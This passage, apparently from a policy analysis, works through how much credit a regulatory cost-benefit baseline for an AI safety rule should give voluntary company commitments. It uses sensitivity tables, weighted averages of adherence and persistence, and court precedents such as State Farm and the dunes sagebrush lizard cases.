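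Existing laws increase the protection in the baseline. Suppose state and EU laws secure 30% of the promised protection, and the analyst gives voluntary commitments half credit for the other 70%. The baseline then includes 65% of the protection. If costs follow the same proportions, the rule's net benefit falls from $1.4 billion to about $0.9 billion.

The size of the risk can matter more than the credit. The next table varies only the yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards.

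| Yearly risk | Net benefit, no credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0 | −$0.35bn | −$0.7bn |
| 0.10% | +$3bn | +$1.4bn | −$0.2bn |
| 0.20% | +$9bn | +$4.9bn | +$0.8bn |

The credit decides whether the rule passes only if the risk is between 0.05% and 0.12% a year. Below that range the rule fails whatever the credit, and above it the rule passes even with full credit. Experts' estimates of the risk could easily differ by more than that, because the event has never happened. An agency that argued at length over the credit but used a single risk estimate would be neglecting the larger uncertainty.

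### Checking the parts of the rule separately

In its 2017 draft appendix, the NRC warns that analysing several requirements together can hide one that isn't worth its cost. The example seems to contain such a requirement, because the measures that go beyond the promises cost $1.2 billion and prevent only $1 billion of harm. A narrower rule that only made the promised safeguards compulsory would have a net benefit $0.2 billion higher than the full rule at every level of credit, if companies fully obeyed either one.

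That could change if the extra money pays for outside checks. Suppose companies would carry out only 90% of the compulsory safeguards if nobody checked. The narrower rule would then lose about $0.3 billion of its value, and the full rule would be better than the narrower one by about $0.1 billion. The checks are worth having if compliance would fall below about 94% without them.

An analyst who doubts that companies will keep their promises should also consider whether they would fully obey a rule. If they carried out only 90% of the full rule and its costs fell in proportion, the break-even credit would drop from 0.94 to 0.84.

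### Why averages mislead

Suppose there are two companies, one with a credit of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Their simple average is 0.5. But if the second company carries 80% of the risk, the weighted credit is:

(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26

At a credit of 0.26, the rule's net benefit is about $2.2 billion instead of $1.4 billion. This assumes that the second company would also bear 80% of the cost. If the two companies would instead spend the same amount on the promised safeguards, the credit should be 0.5 for costs but still 0.26 for benefits, and the net benefit rises to $2.6 billion. This still follows OMB's instruction to measure benefits and costs against one baseline, because both calculations use the same forecast of what each company will do. The credits differ because the riskier company accounts for a larger share of the harm than of the spending.

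The analyst should also multiply the terms for each company before averaging. Suppose two companies carry equal risk, and one has 0.9 for both adherence and persistence while the other has 0.3 for both. Their credits are 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. Averaging adherence and persistence first gives 0.6 for each and a credit of 0.36. Companies that ignore their promises may also be the most likely to drop them, so averaging first would tend to make the credit too low.

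The average should also weight each year by its share of the risk, because later models may be more dangerous. If persistence is 0.9 in the first five years and 0.4 in the next five, the simple average is 0.65. If the later five years carry 80% of the risk, the weighted average is 0.5.

There are no official figures for each developer's share of catastrophic risk. An analyst could estimate these shares from how capable a company's models are, how many people use them and whether anyone can download them, then show the results under several sets of weights. Even a good weighted average does not show the chance that several companies drop their commitments at the same time.

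### Risk forecasts that already include safeguards

The example starts from the risk without safeguards, but experts who forecast an AI catastrophe usually estimate the risk in the world they expect, where companies have at least some safeguards. The NRC had the same difficulty with its models of accident risk, as Travers acknowledged.

At half credit, the promised safeguards reduce the yearly risk in the example from 0.10% to 0.075%. If experts correctly forecast 0.075% and the analyst mistakes this for the risk without the safeguards, the analyst will subtract their effect a second time. The rule's estimated net benefit will then fall from $1.4 billion to about $0.5 billion.

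To avoid this, the analyst has to know what the experts assumed:

- If they assumed no safeguards, the starting risk is 0.075%.
- If they assumed that companies would deliver half of the promised protection, it is 0.10%.
- If they assumed that companies would keep every promise, it is 0.15%.

If the analyst still gives the promises half credit, the rule's net benefit is about $0.5 billion in the first case, $1.4 billion in the second and $3.2 billion in the third. Experts may have assumed that the government would pass a rule like the one under review. If so, their forecast already includes some of that rule's benefits.

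Removing those assumptions afterwards takes a lot of guesswork. It would be better to ask the same experts for three forecasts: one with no safeguards, one with current practices and no new rule, and one with the rule. Their answers would still be uncertain, but the analyst would know which conditions each forecast covered. The second forecast could serve as the baseline, without a separate deduction for the promises.

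### What a court would require

An agency may have to defend its estimate of the credit in court. The leading case, from 1983, also depended on a forecast of what carmakers and their customers would do. The government had required new cars to protect people automatically, with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99%, and people could easily detach most of those belts. NHTSA withdrew the requirement, saying it could not reliably predict even a five-point increase in belt use.

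White (1983) wrote for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* that NHTSA had not justified its decision. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It can act on uncertain evidence, but it can't just cite "substantial uncertainty" as its reason. NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia on belt use. An automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, while people must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip. NHTSA had also failed to consider requiring airbags alone.

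All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but four thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. Judges applying the standard can therefore disagree about how much explanation is enough.

The Court let NHTSA decide how far to generalise from surveys of drivers who already had automatic belts. Those drivers were not typical, and their cars would not start unless the belts were fastened. An agency could similarly decide how much to infer about AI companies from the records of carmakers and nuclear plants, as long as it explained its reasoning.

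On this standard, an agency would take a legal risk if it gave frameworks no credit just because they are voluntary, or full credit just because companies have committed to them. It should present its evidence on coverage, adherence and persistence, and address contrary evidence. If it set persistence low, for example, it should explain why Anthropic's pause in releases in November 2026 did not change its view. It should also explain why it rejected an obvious alternative, such as making only the promised safeguards compulsory. The agency's decision must itself contain all of this, because courts do not accept reasons that its lawyers supply later.

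White wrote that an agency may have to explain more when it revokes a rule than when it never issues one. If an agency declined to regulate AI because it trusted weak promises, that mistake would probably be harder to challenge than if it had repealed an existing rule for the same reason.

Courts have also struck down rules because an agency ignored protections that already existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a rule bringing a type of annuity under federal securities law, arguing that better disclosure would increase competition and efficiency. In *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Sentelle 2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., vacated the rule because the SEC had not assessed how much disclosure state laws already provided. The SEC argued that it had not been required to analyze competition and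 efficiency, but the court held that it had to defend the analysis it had used.

That case concerned state law rather than voluntary promises, and the statute involved required the SEC to consider these effects. Even so, the case suggests that a federal agency would take a serious risk by leaving California's and New York's AI laws out of its baseline.

### Court cases about voluntary conservation plans

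Voluntary promises were the central issue in a case about the dunes sagebrush lizard, which lives among the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico. In 2012 the Fish and Wildlife Service withdrew a proposal to list it as endangered, partly because companies and landowners were joining a voluntary plan in Texas. Rogers (2016), in *Defenders of Wildlife and Center for Biological Diversity v. Sally Jewell*, upheld the decision for the same appeals court. The Service had specific evidence:

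- Participants had enrolled 71% of the lizard's Texas habitat.
- They had paid more than $773,000 in fees.
- A similar plan in New Mexico had reached 83% enrolment, and two major oil and gas operators from that plan had joined the Texas one.

Conservation groups argued that companies would lose interest once the threat of listing had passed. The Service replied that it could propose the listing again at any time, and the court accepted this. The groups also complained that enrolment was higher in the less valuable habitat, which is the same problem as treating a low-risk AI company like a high-risk one. The court found that they had raised this too late and that the Service's approach was reasonable anyway. So a court may accept an unweighted average even though a careful analyst should not use one.

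An agency can also lose in court by giving a voluntary plan too little credit. In *Permian Basin Petroleum Association v. Department of the Interior* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas vacated the listing of the lesser prairie-chicken as threatened because the Fish and Wildlife Service had not properly applied its own policy to a conservation plan by five states. An agency that adopts a written method for giving credit therefore has to follow it, whether or not the result favours regulation.

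The Service reversed its decision in 2024 and listed the lizard as endangered, writing that the voluntary agreements now had a track record and had not reduced the threats enough (Federal Register, 2024). This was a sensible use of new evidence, but it came 12 years after the Service had withdrawn its first proposal. An agency that counts on the threat of regulation to keep AI companies to their promises should consider how quickly it could carry out that threat.

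The government then abandoned the 2024 listing after Texas sued. Stempel (2026), in *U.S. Revokes Endangered Species Listing for Permian Basin Lizard*, reports that the Justice Department admitted a "serious and fundamental" error. The Service had assumed that nobody could restore the habitat and had discounted experimental efforts that showed promise. A settlement on 21 July vacated the listing and requires a new assessment, according to Action News Jax's *Paxton lawsuit prompts end of federal endangered species protection for Texas lizard*. A different administration made the admission as part of a settlement, so it is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled. But it shows that discounting such efforts without good evidence can be as hard to defend as trusting them too much.

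### Is any discount arbitrary?

For AI frameworks, partial credit is probably a better estimate than no credit or full credit, even though nobody can prove that the right value is 0.5 rather than 0.6. Companies are already running some of the promised safeguards, so 0 is too low, but they have withdrawn or missed enough promises that 1 is too high.

The Fish and Wildlife Service gives a conservation effort full credit if it is sufficiently certain that people will carry the effort out and that it will work, and otherwise gives it none. This is simpler than giving partial credit, but a little new evidence can move an effort from full credit to none. Partial credit suits a baseline better because a baseline is meant to be a forecast.

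The choice of number also doesn't always change the result. In the main example, one analyst could choose 0.5 and another 0.9, and both would find that the rule has a net benefit. The objection would be much stronger if their estimates ran from 0.85 to 1, because that range includes the break-even point. The analysis could not then show whether the rule has a net benefit, and officials would have to decide whether it would be worse to adopt an unnecessary rule or to go without a needed one.

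### Does discounting punish companies for publishing?

If every reported lapse lowers the credit, companies might decide to promise and disclose less.

A company that promises a safeguard and delivers it 70% of the time gets some credit under the formula, while one that promises nothing gets none because its coverage is zero. The greater danger is rewarding silence among companies that have made the same promise. Suppose one company discloses that it skipped a promised test for 2 of its 20 releases, and another discloses nothing. If the analyst sets adherence at 0.9 for the first and 1 for the second, the second gets more credit for disclosing less. The analyst should estimate the second company's adherence from the record of similar companies that outsiders have checked. If that record is 0.7, the more open company gets the higher score.

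Credit is part of a forecast, not a reward for good behaviour. A low figure makes a rule look more useful, but it doesn't penalise anyone. Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to want higher credit, and they can seek it by publishing better evidence.

The objection still has some force because one company's disclosures may slightly raise the whole industry's credit, while that company alone suffers the embarrassment. An agency could address this in the rule, for example by requiring fewer inspections of companies with good audit records.

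An agency considering an AI rule could also announce in advance what evidence it will accept. For example, it could tell companies that it will give more credit for audit reports and records of completed tests than for new promises. The Fish and Wildlife Service published its own criteria partly to help states and others design plans that would make a listing unnecessary, and it expected four of the six such plans developed each year to succeed.
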